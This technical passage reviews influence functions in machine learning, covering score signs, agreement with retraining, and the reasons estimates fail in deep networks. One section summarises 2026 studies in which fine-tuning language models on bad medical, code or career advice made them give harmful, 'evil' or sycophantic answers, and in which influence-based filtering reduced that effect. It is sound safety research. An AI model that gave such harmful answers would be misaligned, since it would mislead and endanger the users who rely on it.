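| Nearest zero | −0.01 |
| Most negative | −1.2 |
| Lowest ranked, sorting by S | −1.2 |
| Lowest ranked, sorting by the raw derivative | 0.9 |
| Lowest ranked, sorting by absolute value | −0.01 |

Han and colleagues use the phrase for scores near zero. Because they standardise the scores first, they select the examples whose scores are closest to the average. Grens and colleagues also treat values near zero as negligible and regard the largest absolute values as the most important to check. Koh and Liang likewise chose the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores when they compared their estimates with the results of retraining.

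Ye and colleagues use "smallest influential" differently, apparently to mean the examples with the lowest values, not those with the weakest effects. In a test on text generation, they expect training examples of the same type as the test example to have the greatest influence, but they look for them among the "smallest influential" ones.

Someone who confuses these meanings could dismiss the most important data point. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* re-examines a trial of small loans to about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to the loans lowered household profits by 4.55 dollars every two weeks, though the estimate was not statistically significant. Removing one household changes the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars. By the paper's formula, this household has a score of −4.95 (the paper's text omits the minus sign), which would put it at or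 near the bottom of a list sorted from highest to lowest. The paper calls the data points with the most negative scores the "most influential set".

### Reporting scores near zero

Anyone who publishes influence scores should report the mean of the unstandardised scores over the whole training set. If that mean is far from zero compared with the scores discussed, possible reasons include a penalty missing from the gradients and unfinished training. It also helps to state whether a ranking uses signed or absolute values.

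Scores smaller in size than the mean are best treated as having no sign, since handling the penalty differently or training a little longer could reverse it. Koh and Liang got noisier scores when they used one run of their stochastic estimator instead of averaging ten. They could still identify the most influential examples, but the same noise more easily reverses the sign of a small score. Jørgensen and colleagues nevertheless divide training examples into harmful and helpful exactly at zero.

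In *Less Is Better*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested using zero as the cut-off for deciding which training examples to keep. They trained logistic regressions on 14 datasets, added up each training example's influence over a validation set, and measured the loss on separate test data. Dropping examples from the harmful side of zero gave a lower test loss than the full training set on five datasets and a higher one on nine. They also tried keeping examples at random, with a probability that fell smoothly as the estimated harm increased. This gave a lower loss than the full training set on 12 datasets, though often by a small margin. They attribute the difference to the sharp cut-off, which they say fits the selection too closely to one validation set because an arbitrarily small change in a score near zero can decide whether an example stays.

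## What happened when researchers removed the examples and retrained?

Removing the highest-scoring training examples and retraining has usually changed models in the direction the scores predict. Results for the most negative scores are weaker and less consistent, and in deep networks a single example's score often doesn't match the effect measured by retraining without it. Some experiments test whether the loss or confidence moved in the predicted direction, and others test whether examples with higher scores had larger effects. Many report only a correlation between predicted and actual changes.

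The predicted signs can be wrong even when the correlation is high. Suppose the formula predicts that removing three examples, one at a time, will change the test loss by +0.01, +0.02 and +0.03, and retraining gives −0.03, −0.02 and −0.01. The correlation is 1, but every sign is wrong because each prediction is 0.04 too high. Stopping training early can produce a constant offset like this.

The formula can also predict every sign correctly but put the examples in the wrong order. Suppose the predicted changes for four examples are −0.011, −0.009, 0.009 and 0.011, and the actual changes are −0.009, −0.011, 0.011 and 0.009. The correlation is 0.98 because the formula has separated the supporting examples from the opposing ones, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order, is 0.6.

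### One example at a time

Koh and Liang tested single removals on their classifier of handwritten digits, a logistic regression with 55,000 training images. They picked a misclassified test image and found the 500 training images with the largest scores of either sign. They removed each of these in turn, retrained without it, and plotted the actual change in test loss against the predicted change, S/n. For these images, the two matched closely in sign and size as well as order. The match was still good when they estimated the scores with LiSSA.

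The researchers' second test used a small convolutional network, which does not meet the formula's assumptions. The network had not reached a minimum after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The loss also curved downward in some directions, so they added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

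After removing an image, Koh and Liang trained the network for another 30,000 steps from its existing parameters instead of retraining it from scratch. This avoids much of the randomness of a new start, but it measures how the existing model would adjust, which may differ from what a newly trained model would predict. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat the training process as part of the definition of influence. In practice, the difference may be small. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared the two procedures and found that influence scores correlated about equally well with the results of both.

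Koh and Liang tested the 500 training images with the largest scores, less than 1% of the training set. The 2020 paper used a similar small network and a tenth of the digits to test two groups: the 100 training images with the highest scores and 100 around the 30th percentile. With a penalty on large parameters, the scores agreed well with retraining for the top 100, but much less well for the lower-scoring images. Even for the top 100, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

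### Deeper networks

The same paper then tried larger networks on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. For each network it used two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. It removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the rank correlations for networks trained with a penalty, from the smallest and shallowest network to the deepest:

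| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Agreement between the estimates and the retraining results mostly falls as the networks get deeper, and is usually lower for the median test image. With only 40 training images, chance would produce a rank correlation beyond ±0.31 about 5% of the time, so three of the four results for ResNet50 are compatible with no relationship.

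These figures measure how well the scores ordered the images, but they also give some evidence about the signs. If half of the 40 images had positive scores, half had negative scores and every sign was right, the rank correlation would average about 0.75 even if the order within each half was random. A value of 0.22 therefore means that either most of the 40 scores had the same sign or many of the signs were wrong.

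The paper also reports a test on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. For two test images, the correlations between the scores and the retraining results were below 0.15 over the 50 most influential photographs. But when the network trained for two more passes on all the photographs, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million would probably have a much smaller effect, so the low correlations may reflect noise in the retraining as much as errors in the scores. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions in neural networks estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures. The 2020 paper suggests removing groups of examples instead, since a group's effect should be easier to distinguish from noise.

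### Adding up the scores of a group

The influence formula is linear, so it predicts a group's effect by adding its members' scores and dividing by n. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* tested these sums on logistic regressions for five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, Koh, Ang and colleagues formed up to 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They wanted groups whose removal would change the model substantially, so they chose many whose members had similar features, the same label, or strongly positive or negative scores for one test input.

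They then retrained the model once for each group, leaving that group out. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, and the two effects tended to have the same sign, but the predicted sizes were often far off. Removing a group with a positive total usually raised the test loss by more than the formula predicted. Groups with a negative total showed no such pattern.

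The causes are the same as for single removals in the ten-label model. The parameters tend to move further than predicted, and the test loss curves upward. The resulting errors add up for supporting groups and partly cancel for opposing groups.

Removing several labels at once makes the imbalance larger. In the ten-label model, the summed scores predict that removing four of the 1s will raise the test loss by 0.1, but the loss rises by 0.182 after retraining. The scores also predict that removing both 0s will lower the loss by 0.2, and the actual fall cannot exceed 0.223, the entire original loss.

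The sum of the scores can have the wrong sign, even in logistic regression. Koh, Ang and colleagues showed this with 120 artificial data points, each with 60 features. For some pairs of points, the sum had the opposite sign from a more accurate estimate that recalculates the Hessian without the pair. The researchers deliberately chose the pairs and the test input to produce disagreement, so the example shows only that such reversals are possible.

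Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the sum by dividing it by the share of the data that remains and adding a term for the difference between the group's curvature and the average curvature. In the ten-label model every example has the same curvature, so the added term is zero. For the four 1s, the division gives 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, much closer to the actual 0.182.

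On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, the correction helped most with large groups. When researchers removed more than 36% of the images at random, it almost always improved the correlation between estimated and retrained effects by over 40%. On a neural network with two hidden layers, both the plain sum and the corrected one underestimated the effects of groups, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

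### BERT without a tenth of its training data

Han and colleagues tested the signs directly. They trained BERT on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks, sentiment analysis of film reviews and inference on sentence pairs. To save computation, they updated only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the final output layer.

For each of 50 test reviews and 30 test pairs, the researchers removed the 1,000 training examples with the most positive scores, retrained the model, and measured the change in its confidence. They did the same with the 1,000 most negative scores, the 1,000 nearest zero and a random 1,000, and repeated everything with five random seeds. The table gives the average changes in percentage points and the difference from random removal.

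| Examples removed | Sentiment | Compared with random | Inference | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | −6.00 (±1.12) | −4.33 | −11.62 (±2.09) | −11.75 |
| Most negative | +0.17 (±0.50) | +1.84 | +2.01 (±1.44) | +1.88 |
| Nearest zero | −1.30 (±0.54) | +0.37 | +1.01 (±0.97) | +0.88 |
| Random | −1.67 (±0.54) | 0 | +0.13 (±1.07) | 0 |

Random removal is a useful comparison because a model with less training data may become less confident whichever examples it loses. In the sentiment test, removing 1,000 random examples lowered confidence by 1.67 points, while removing the examples with the most negative scores left it almost unchanged. The negative scores therefore did identify examples that were lowering confidence.

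The evidence is much stronger for the positive scores. If the ± figures are independent errors, removing the most positive examples differs from random removal by about 3.5 times the combined error for sentiment and 5 times for inference. For the most negative examples, the difference is about 2.5 times the combined error for sentiment and about equal to it for inference. That last difference has the predicted sign but could easily be due to chance.

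The experiment checked the average direction of change for groups of 1,000 examples. It didn't test whether any single example's score had the right sign, or whether the scores ranked the examples correctly within a group.

### Why removing opposing examples did less

One likely reason is that the model was already confident. A prediction made with 97% confidence can gain at most three percentage points, but it can lose far more.

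Log-odds have no such ceiling, so they allow a fairer comparison. Suppose removing supporting examples lowers the log-odds by as much as removing opposing examples raises them. If the starting confidence is 0.97, a log-odds shift that lowers confidence by 4.3 points one way would raise it by only 1.8 points the other way, which almost exactly matches the sentiment results. A starting confidence of about 0.98 would reproduce the inference results, with a fall of 11.75 points and a rise of 1.9.

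The calculation shows that the ceiling could account for the whole difference, but it can't establish that the two sides were equally strong, because Han and colleagues report only changes, averaged over test inputs with different levels of confidence.

If the test loss uses the true label, it has more room to fall when the prediction is wrong. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) compares its own influence method with TracIn and TRAK on one misclassified test input. For each method, it removes the 2% or 10% of training examples ranked as most harmful to that input, retrains a convolutional network, and measures how far the loss falls. This is a better test of opposing examples, but a single test input can't show how often the signs are right.

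The examples at one end of a ranking may also have more influence than those at the other. Influence scores sum to zero at an exact minimum, but a few large scores on one side can balance many small ones on the other. With eighty 1s and twenty 0s, removing ten of the 1s lowers confidence in the label 1 by 2.2 points, while removing ten of the opposing 0s raises it by 8.9, because each 0 has four times the influence of a 1. In Han and colleagues' models, the opposing influence may have been spread over more examples, so that removing 1,000 of them took away less of it.

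Changing the label proportions can also affect confidence. Suppose a training set has 5,000 examples of each label, and all 1,000 supporting examples have the predicted label. Removing them leaves four examples of that label for every five of the other, which could by itself lower the log-odds by about 0.22. At a confidence of 0.95, that is a fall of 1.2 points. Removing 1,000 examples of the other label instead would raise confidence by 1.0 point, about half the size of the effects that Han and colleagues found for the most negative scores.

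Random removal doesn't control for this, because it removes examples with each label in roughly their usual proportions. A stricter comparison would remove random examples with the same labels as the high-scoring or low-scoring ones. Koh, Ang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a dataset labelled by 28 automatic rules, each of which could assign only one of the two labels. Removing all the examples labelled by a rule that applied widely changed the balance of the labels, which improved the model's results on one label and worsened them on the other.

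### Retraining language models

Many tests on language models remove only the highest-scoring examples. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who used influence functions to study how models learn 15 grammatical patterns. Among training sentences that didn't directly contain a pattern, removing the most influential ones lowered the model's accuracy on that pattern more than removing the same number at random. This supports the positive scores but doesn't test the negative ones.

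*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a similar design for GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers add up each training passage's signed scores over 50 validation passages, remove between 50 and 300 of the highest-scoring passages and retrain, with random removal as a control. They also use a ranking test called the linear datamodeling score. They train models on 100 random subsets, each containing half the data, and check whether the summed scores put the subsets in the same order as the models' actual losses. This test combines supporting and opposing examples, so a good result doesn't show that the scores for both are accurate.

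Before looking at influence scores, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the training sentences with a chosen grammatical pattern, or all those about a chosen fact, and trained a second model without them. If only the original model got a test sentence right, they could infer that it had learned from the removed sentences. They then checked whether those sentences had high influence scores for the original model. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. The experiment tests whether influence functions find the right data, but not whether removing a particular sentence has the predicted effect.

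In two 2026 experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers removed examples from both ends of the ranking. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistakes in mathematics. Another language model judged how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were.

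Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every case. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. Ordinary influence functions worked, but a variant worked better. Instead of the loss on a test answer, it used the strength of a pattern inside the network that the researchers had linked to the trait.

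Half of each dataset was harmless, so any method that could tell harmful examples from harmless ones would have done well. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by using only harmful examples. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it each of 44 questions ten times. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned.

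The model trained on all the bad advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples and retraining cut this rate to about 40%, while removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Each result was an average over 12 training runs with different random seeds and data orders.

Removing the lowest-scoring examples had about twice the effect of removing the highest-scoring ones, the reverse of Han and colleagues' result. A rate of 45% can rise or fall substantially, so the effect of removing low-scoring examples was not limited by a ceiling. The reversal suggests that examples with positive scores don't always have the larger effect.

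Removing a fifth of the examples also shortened training, but repeating some of the remaining examples to make up the steps gave almost the same results, so the shorter training wasn't the cause. The influence scores also measured more than how harmful each piece of advice was. When Paulo and colleagues used a harmfulness classifier called WildGuard instead, removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the least harmful fifth raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. On a mixture of good and bad advice, however, filtering with WildGuard changed the rate about as much as filtering with the influence scores did, which supports the view that mixed datasets are an easier test.

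This experiment targeted a judged behaviour rather than the loss on one test input. To compute the scores, Paulo and colleagues sampled the model's answers and weighted each answer's gradient by how its mark compared with the average for the same question. The scores predict whether an example makes the worse answers more likely, but not how many percentage points the misalignment rate will change. The researchers used the same questions for scoring and evaluation, although scoring with only half of them gave the same pattern.

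They also tested the whole ranking by sorting the examples by score, dividing them into ten equal groups and training a separate model on each. The model trained on the lowest-scoring group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points lower than a model trained on a random tenth of the examples, and the model trained on the highest-scoring group had a rate about 20 points higher. The rate generally rose from group to group, though not at every step, so the scores were informative about the middle of the ranking too.

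A model trained on only a low-scoring 5% of the bad advice still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas more than 95% of the original model's answers were aligned. These examples can thus cause misalignment when used alone but reduce it as part of a larger dataset.

This can happen even in a model that predicts a simple average. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0, and training moves it to 7, the average of the training values 10 and 4. Removing the 4 would raise the prediction to 10, so including the 4 lowers it. Yet training on the 4 alone would raise the prediction from 0 to 4. An influence score measures an example's effect relative to the rest of the training set, so an example with a negative score can still move an untrained model toward the prediction. Paulo and colleagues also selected the lowest-scoring fifth by rank, so some of those examples may not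 have had negative scores.

The scores also depended on the model. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores computed on Qwen or Llama models, the gap between the effects of removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. For advice about cars, the rank correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative. Even two training runs of the same model with different random seeds gave scores that correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

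## Why can the sign be wrong for a neural network?

An influence score describes a small change to the existing network, but a retrained network can differ from the existing one for reasons that have little to do with the missing example. Bae and colleagues removed one training example at a time, retrained the model, and compared the actual change in test loss with the change predicted by the score. The correlation was 0.999 for a logistic regression and 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) with two hidden layers. If predicted and actual changes are unrelated, and actual rises and falls are equally common, about half of the predicted signs will be wrong.

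The same scores had a correlation of 0.974 with the result of a different kind of retraining, which keeps the network near its current parameters and predictions. Bae and colleagues call this result the proximal Bregman response.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues started with ordinary retraining and altered it one step at a time until it matched the influence calculation. After each step, they measured how much the network's outputs had changed.

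Ordinary retraining starts again from the network's random initial parameters. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit the data equally well in many ways, and its final parameters depend on its initial ones. Influence functions describe small changes to the trained parameters, so retraining from those parameters is a closer comparison. The difference between the results of these two retraining methods is the warm-start gap.

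Damping creates the proximity gap because it acts like a penalty that ordinary retraining doesn't have. Adding λ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_now‖² for moving away from the current parameters, θ_now.

The non-convergence gap is the constant offset, described earlier, that appears when training stopped before the minimum.

The last two sources are approximation errors. Linearisation error comes from treating the network's response as linear, and solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately, for example with LiSSA.

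For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places. The table gives Bae and colleagues' averages for three neural networks, measured as distances between outputs on the training data. The scales differ between networks, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

| Source | Perceptron, clothing images | ResNet-20, digits | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
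| Proximity gap | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The three gaps account for nearly all of the disagreement. A stronger penalty on large parameters reduced this disagreement, and longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap. Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship between agreement and network depth, although the 2020 paper had found worse agreement in deeper networks.

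### The proximal Bregman response

To find this response for one training example, Bae and colleagues continue training from the existing parameters, but with a different objective:

(average mismatch with current predictions) − (1/n) · L(train, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_now‖²

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training set, measured by a Bregman divergence that is zero when the predictions stay the same. The second term rewards a higher loss on the chosen example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their current values. Without the second term, the existing network would be the best solution, even if training had stopped early.

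With cross-entropy loss, the first term amounts to replacing every training label with the network's current probabilities. In the ten-label model that stopped at a confidence of 0.75, all ten labels become "1 with probability 0.75". Without damping, removing a 1 then lowers the confidence to 0.722 and raises the test loss by 0.038, close to the score's estimate of 0.033. Ordinary retraining without that 1 would also finish the interrupted training, so the confidence would rise to 0.778 and the test loss would fall by 0.036. The score therefore has the right sign for the proximal Bregman response but the wrong sign for the change from the existing model to the retrained one.

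Bae and colleagues found the same contrast in four convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. The table shows how well the scores correlated with each kind of retraining:

| Network | From the original starting point | From existing parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
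| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 training images per network, so the individual figures for ordinary retraining are imprecise. The response is the modified form of retraining that Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against. The match with it was also weaker for rank order than for size, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.99.

### A correct answer to a different question

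Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually assume, and they reject the 2020 paper's description of them as "fragile". They argue that the effect of training for longer is a nuisance, so a score that excludes it may be more useful than a comparison with retraining. They also argue that common uses don't need the exact effect of removing an example. In one test, they gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images and ranked the images by self-influence. When they used the proximal Bregman response instead of the influence formula, checking 20% of the images in ranked order would find over 80% of the wrong labels. Ordinary influence scores worked about as well.

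That test can't settle whether the signs are right, because self-influence is never negative, whether the label is correct or incorrect. Reading a negative score as "the model would have been more confident without this example" makes a claim about a network trained without the example. The proximal Bregman response instead describes a network that has already learned from the example and then partly unlearns it, while its other predictions stay almost fixed. If the example helped the network develop a feature that it now uses for thousands of other inputs, the penalty on changed predictions would preserve much of that feature, but a network trained without the example might not have developed it.

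The response also depends on the amount of damping the researcher chooses. In the two-parameter example with an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, the score was −2.1 without damping and slightly positive with damping of 1. Each sign is correct for the response used to compute it, but removing the example can't both raise and lower the test loss. Damping matters in practice too. Koh and Liang found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradients, and Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that used different damping strengths for the two methods.

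In an appendix, Bae and colleagues removed the effect of longer training on four small networks as Wei and colleagues did, by continuing training both with and without the chosen example. This raised the correlations with the scores from between 0.05 and 0.44 to between 0.52 and 0.92. Their reply is convincing on that part of the disagreement, since few people want a score to include the effect of unfinished training. The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, because it is the difference between a network that unlearns an example and one that never learned it. The scores are good estimates of small changes to an existing network, but that doesn't justify using their signs to predict what a network trained from scratch would do.

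### When a straight line gives the wrong direction

The straight-line approximation can produce a wrong sign even without the three gaps. If removing an example moves the parameters by Δθ, the test loss changes by approximately

∇L(test)ᵀΔθ + ½ · Δθᵀ H_test Δθ

where H_test is the Hessian of the test loss. The influence formula keeps only the first term. The second can't be negative where the test loss is convex, so leaving it out makes the estimate too low. If the test gradient is nearly zero, the first term is small, and the second can turn a predicted fall into a rise.

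If the test value is 2.9, the earlier model that predicts the average of its training values, 1, 2 and 6, still predicts 3, so its loss (half the squared error) is 0.005. The 6 has a score of −0.3, which implies that removing it would lower the loss by 0.1. That is impossible because the loss can't go below zero. The formula estimates that the prediction will move from 3 to 2, which would take it past the test value and raise the loss by 0.4. In fact the prediction moves to 1.5, and the loss rises by 0.975.

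In logistic regression with two labels, the curvature of the test loss can't reverse a sign in this way, because the loss depends only on the log-odds of the label and always falls as the log-odds rise. For any step in the parameters, the straight-line estimate of the change in loss therefore has the same sign as the true change.

With three labels, the estimated and actual changes in test loss can have opposite signs. Suppose a network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and removing a training example raises the network's raw output for B by 1 and lowers its raw output for C by 1.1. Under a linear estimate, the test loss for label A falls by 0.02, because C's output falls slightly more than B's rises. But the softmax exponentiates the outputs, so B's increase has a larger effect than C's decrease. The loss actually rises by 0.19, and the probability of A drops to about 0.50.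 In a neural network, the signs can differ even with two labels, because the log-odds are a nonlinear function of the parameters.

The estimated step in the parameters has an error of its own, which can push the result either way. The ten-label model shows both errors:

| | Removing a 1 | Removing a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line estimate of the change in test loss | +0.0250 | −0.1000 |
| Correction for the curvature of the test loss | +0.0013 | +0.0180 |
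| Correction for the size of the parameter step | +0.0019 | −0.0234 |
| Actual change | +0.0282 | −0.1054 |

The curvature correction is positive in both columns, as convexity requires. The correction for the step is positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, where it outweighs the curvature correction. The total correction is therefore positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, so adding a fixed allowance in one direction cannot make the scores safe.

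The step is often too small in models with many parameters. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions*, the usual scores tend to underestimate the effects of removal when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, even in logistic regression. An underestimate alone doesn't reverse the sign. The sign reverses only if the step has the wrong direction or the neglected curvature outweighs the estimate.

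### A bound on wrong signs

Ye and colleagues define the error of an influence estimator as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen training example the wrong sign. They measure influence on a whole validation set. They prove that this probability is at most

exp(−2μ²/R²)

where μ describes how far the estimates lie from zero and R describes the validation loss near the current parameters. To find μ, average the estimates for all examples whose true influence is positive, do the same for those whose true influence is negative, and take whichever average is closer to zero. (The theorem uses the smallest such value over a whole class of estimators.) R is the highest validation loss within a distance γ of the current parameters, where γ is the furthest that changing any one example's weight would move them.

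The theorem assumes that the estimates have a positive mean for examples with positive true influence and a negative mean for the others. Ye and colleagues call this assumption mild because it requires only that the estimator do better than random guessing. A correlation of 0.032 suggests that even this assumption may fail if the true influence is the effect of retraining a neural network from scratch.

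R combines the validation loss at the current parameters with its sharpness, which is how much it can rise within the distance γ. Where the validation loss is sharp, a small movement of the parameters can change it greatly, and a straight line estimates that change badly even if the movement is exactly right. The bound therefore weakens as sharpness increases.

Ye and colleagues tested this idea on photographs with many wrong labels. During training, the scores' success at finding those labels closely followed the network's validation accuracy. This held for both LiSSA, which uses the Hessian, and TracIn, which doesn't. Ye and colleagues conclude that the main problem lies in estimating the change in loss, not the movement of the parameters. But the cause could also be that the gradients of wrongly labelled examples shrink as the network memorises them, which would weaken both methods. Bae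 and colleagues' scores also matched changes in test loss well once the network stayed near its existing parameters, so sharpness can't explain most of the disagreement in their experiments.

The bound is a weak numerical guarantee for single removals. Suppose the validation set for the ten-label model is a single input labelled 1. The estimated changes in loss are 0.025 and −0.1, so μ is 0.025, and R is 0.405. Under the bound, up to 99% of the signs could be wrong, although all of them are right. Using the scores before dividing by n, as Ye and colleagues' standard formula does, would lower the bound to 47%. But dividing by n doesn't change a score's sign, so the bound is more useful for identifying what makes errors likely than for calculating how many there are.

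Flattening the validation loss doesn't necessarily improve the standard score. It reduces R, but it also reduces μ because the scores shrink, as described earlier.

### Signs that reverse during training

An influence score computed after training estimates an example's effect at the network's final state, and the same example may have had the opposite effect earlier in training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) trained a small two-layer network to list the features of objects such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

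While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, extra weight on the dog lowered its loss on the sparrow. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, extra weight on the dog raised that loss. The dog's score S for the sparrow would thus have been positive at first and negative later. (Lee and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a helpful example has a negative value.)

They checked this by retraining the network without the dog and comparing its losses with the original network's throughout training. The differences followed the same pattern as their influence estimates, including the change of sign. In another experiment, they left out an example for only a short part of training, which had the largest effect when the example's estimated influence was at its peak. The network was simple enough for them to derive the influence of its training examples by hand, so the experiments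 show that reversals occur but not how common they are in large networks.

A partly trained network's Hessian may have no inverse, so Lee and colleagues mainly used an estimate that doesn't need one. They sampled many sets of parameters near the current ones and measured the covariance between the losses on two examples. If the covariance is positive, the losses tend to rise and fall together, and each example supports the other.

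This also suggests why a sign can flip when a network moves from one way of solving a problem to another. The covariance then has two parts: the average covariance within each solution, and a part that arises because the two solutions have different losses. If the sampled parameters include the old solution with probability π, the second part is

π(1 − π) · (difference in loss on the first example) · (difference in loss on the second)

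Suppose the covariance within each solution is −0.1, and the new solution lowers the loss by 1 on one example and 2 on the other. If the samples are split evenly between the solutions, the between-solution part of the covariance is 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5, so the total is +0.4. If 99% of the samples come from one solution, the total is about −0.08. The examples therefore oppose each other before and after the transition but support each other midway through.

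Lee and colleagues saw similar reversals in Pythia, a family of open language models. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, supported each other very early in training, then came to oppose each other as the models learned to tell them apart. In a small language model, the researchers also gave extra weight to repeated patterns in the text. This sped up the formation of induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern seen earlier, but it worked much better when the heads were starting to form than before.

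Removing an example from all of training removes both its early and late effects, so the resulting change in test loss can have a different sign from the final score. TracIn sums effects over training, but Lee and colleagues point out that opposite effects can cancel in such a sum and hide an example that mattered at two different stages.

### How far ahead a score can predict

Further training also makes a score less reliable. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence functions in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* and found ways around four of them. For instance, they show that the training loss doesn't have to be convex, and criticise Bae and colleagues for relying on convexity. If the loss has an invertible Hessian at a point where its gradient is zero, then the slightly reweighted loss also has a zero-gradient point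 nearby, and the usual formula gives the direction to it. However, retraining isn't guaranteed to end at that nearby point.

Schioppa and colleagues found no way to avoid assuming that a small change in an example's weight leads to a proportionally small change in the parameters. They prove an upper limit on how far apart the parameters of two training runs can drift when the runs differ only in that weight. The limit grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates (the sizes of the training steps). If the distance doubled every 100 steps, it would grow about a thousandfold in 1,000 steps. The actual distance could be far below the limit, so they measured it for BERT and for a ResNet that classifies photographs, and found that it grew exponentially in both.

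They then tested how long the scores remain useful. For each of 32 training examples, they started from a partly or fully trained network, reduced the example's weight by 0.01 and continued training. At each step they compared the scores with the actual changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. Every run used the same order of data and the same random choices, so chance differences between runs can't explain the decline.

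This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' finding that confidence moved in the predicted direction after they retrained BERT. They removed 1,000 examples at a time and averaged over many test inputs, whereas Schioppa and colleagues made a tiny change to one example and looked at individual effects.

Schioppa and colleagues suggest using scores for short-term corrections instead. When a network misclassifies an input, they train it for up to 50 more steps, either on the examples that most strongly oppose its prediction or on the strongest supporting examples, relabelled with the input's correct label. For comparison, they relabelled random training examples that had the predicted label. On film reviews, both methods corrected mistakes more reliably than the comparison. On photographs, training on opposing examples didn't work, because only 54% of them had the input's correct label, and relabelling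 supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2%.

### Different runs, different effects

Most training runs also differ in their random choices, which can change the effect of removing an example. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, repeatedly trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and another to tell As from Bs. They varied only the starting parameters, the order of the data or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). The table shows the average correlation between two networks' scores, and between their leave-one-out retraining results.

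| What differed | Influence scores, digits | Retraining, digits | Influence scores, letters | Retraining, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Order of the data | 0.071 | 0.112 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Batch size | 0.011 | 0.147 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The effects measured by retraining were almost as inconsistent as the scores. So even if users want to know the effect of removing an example, that effect may not have a stable sign to estimate. The networks were at least 95% accurate, so many test losses were probably close to zero, which would leave little for any one example to change.

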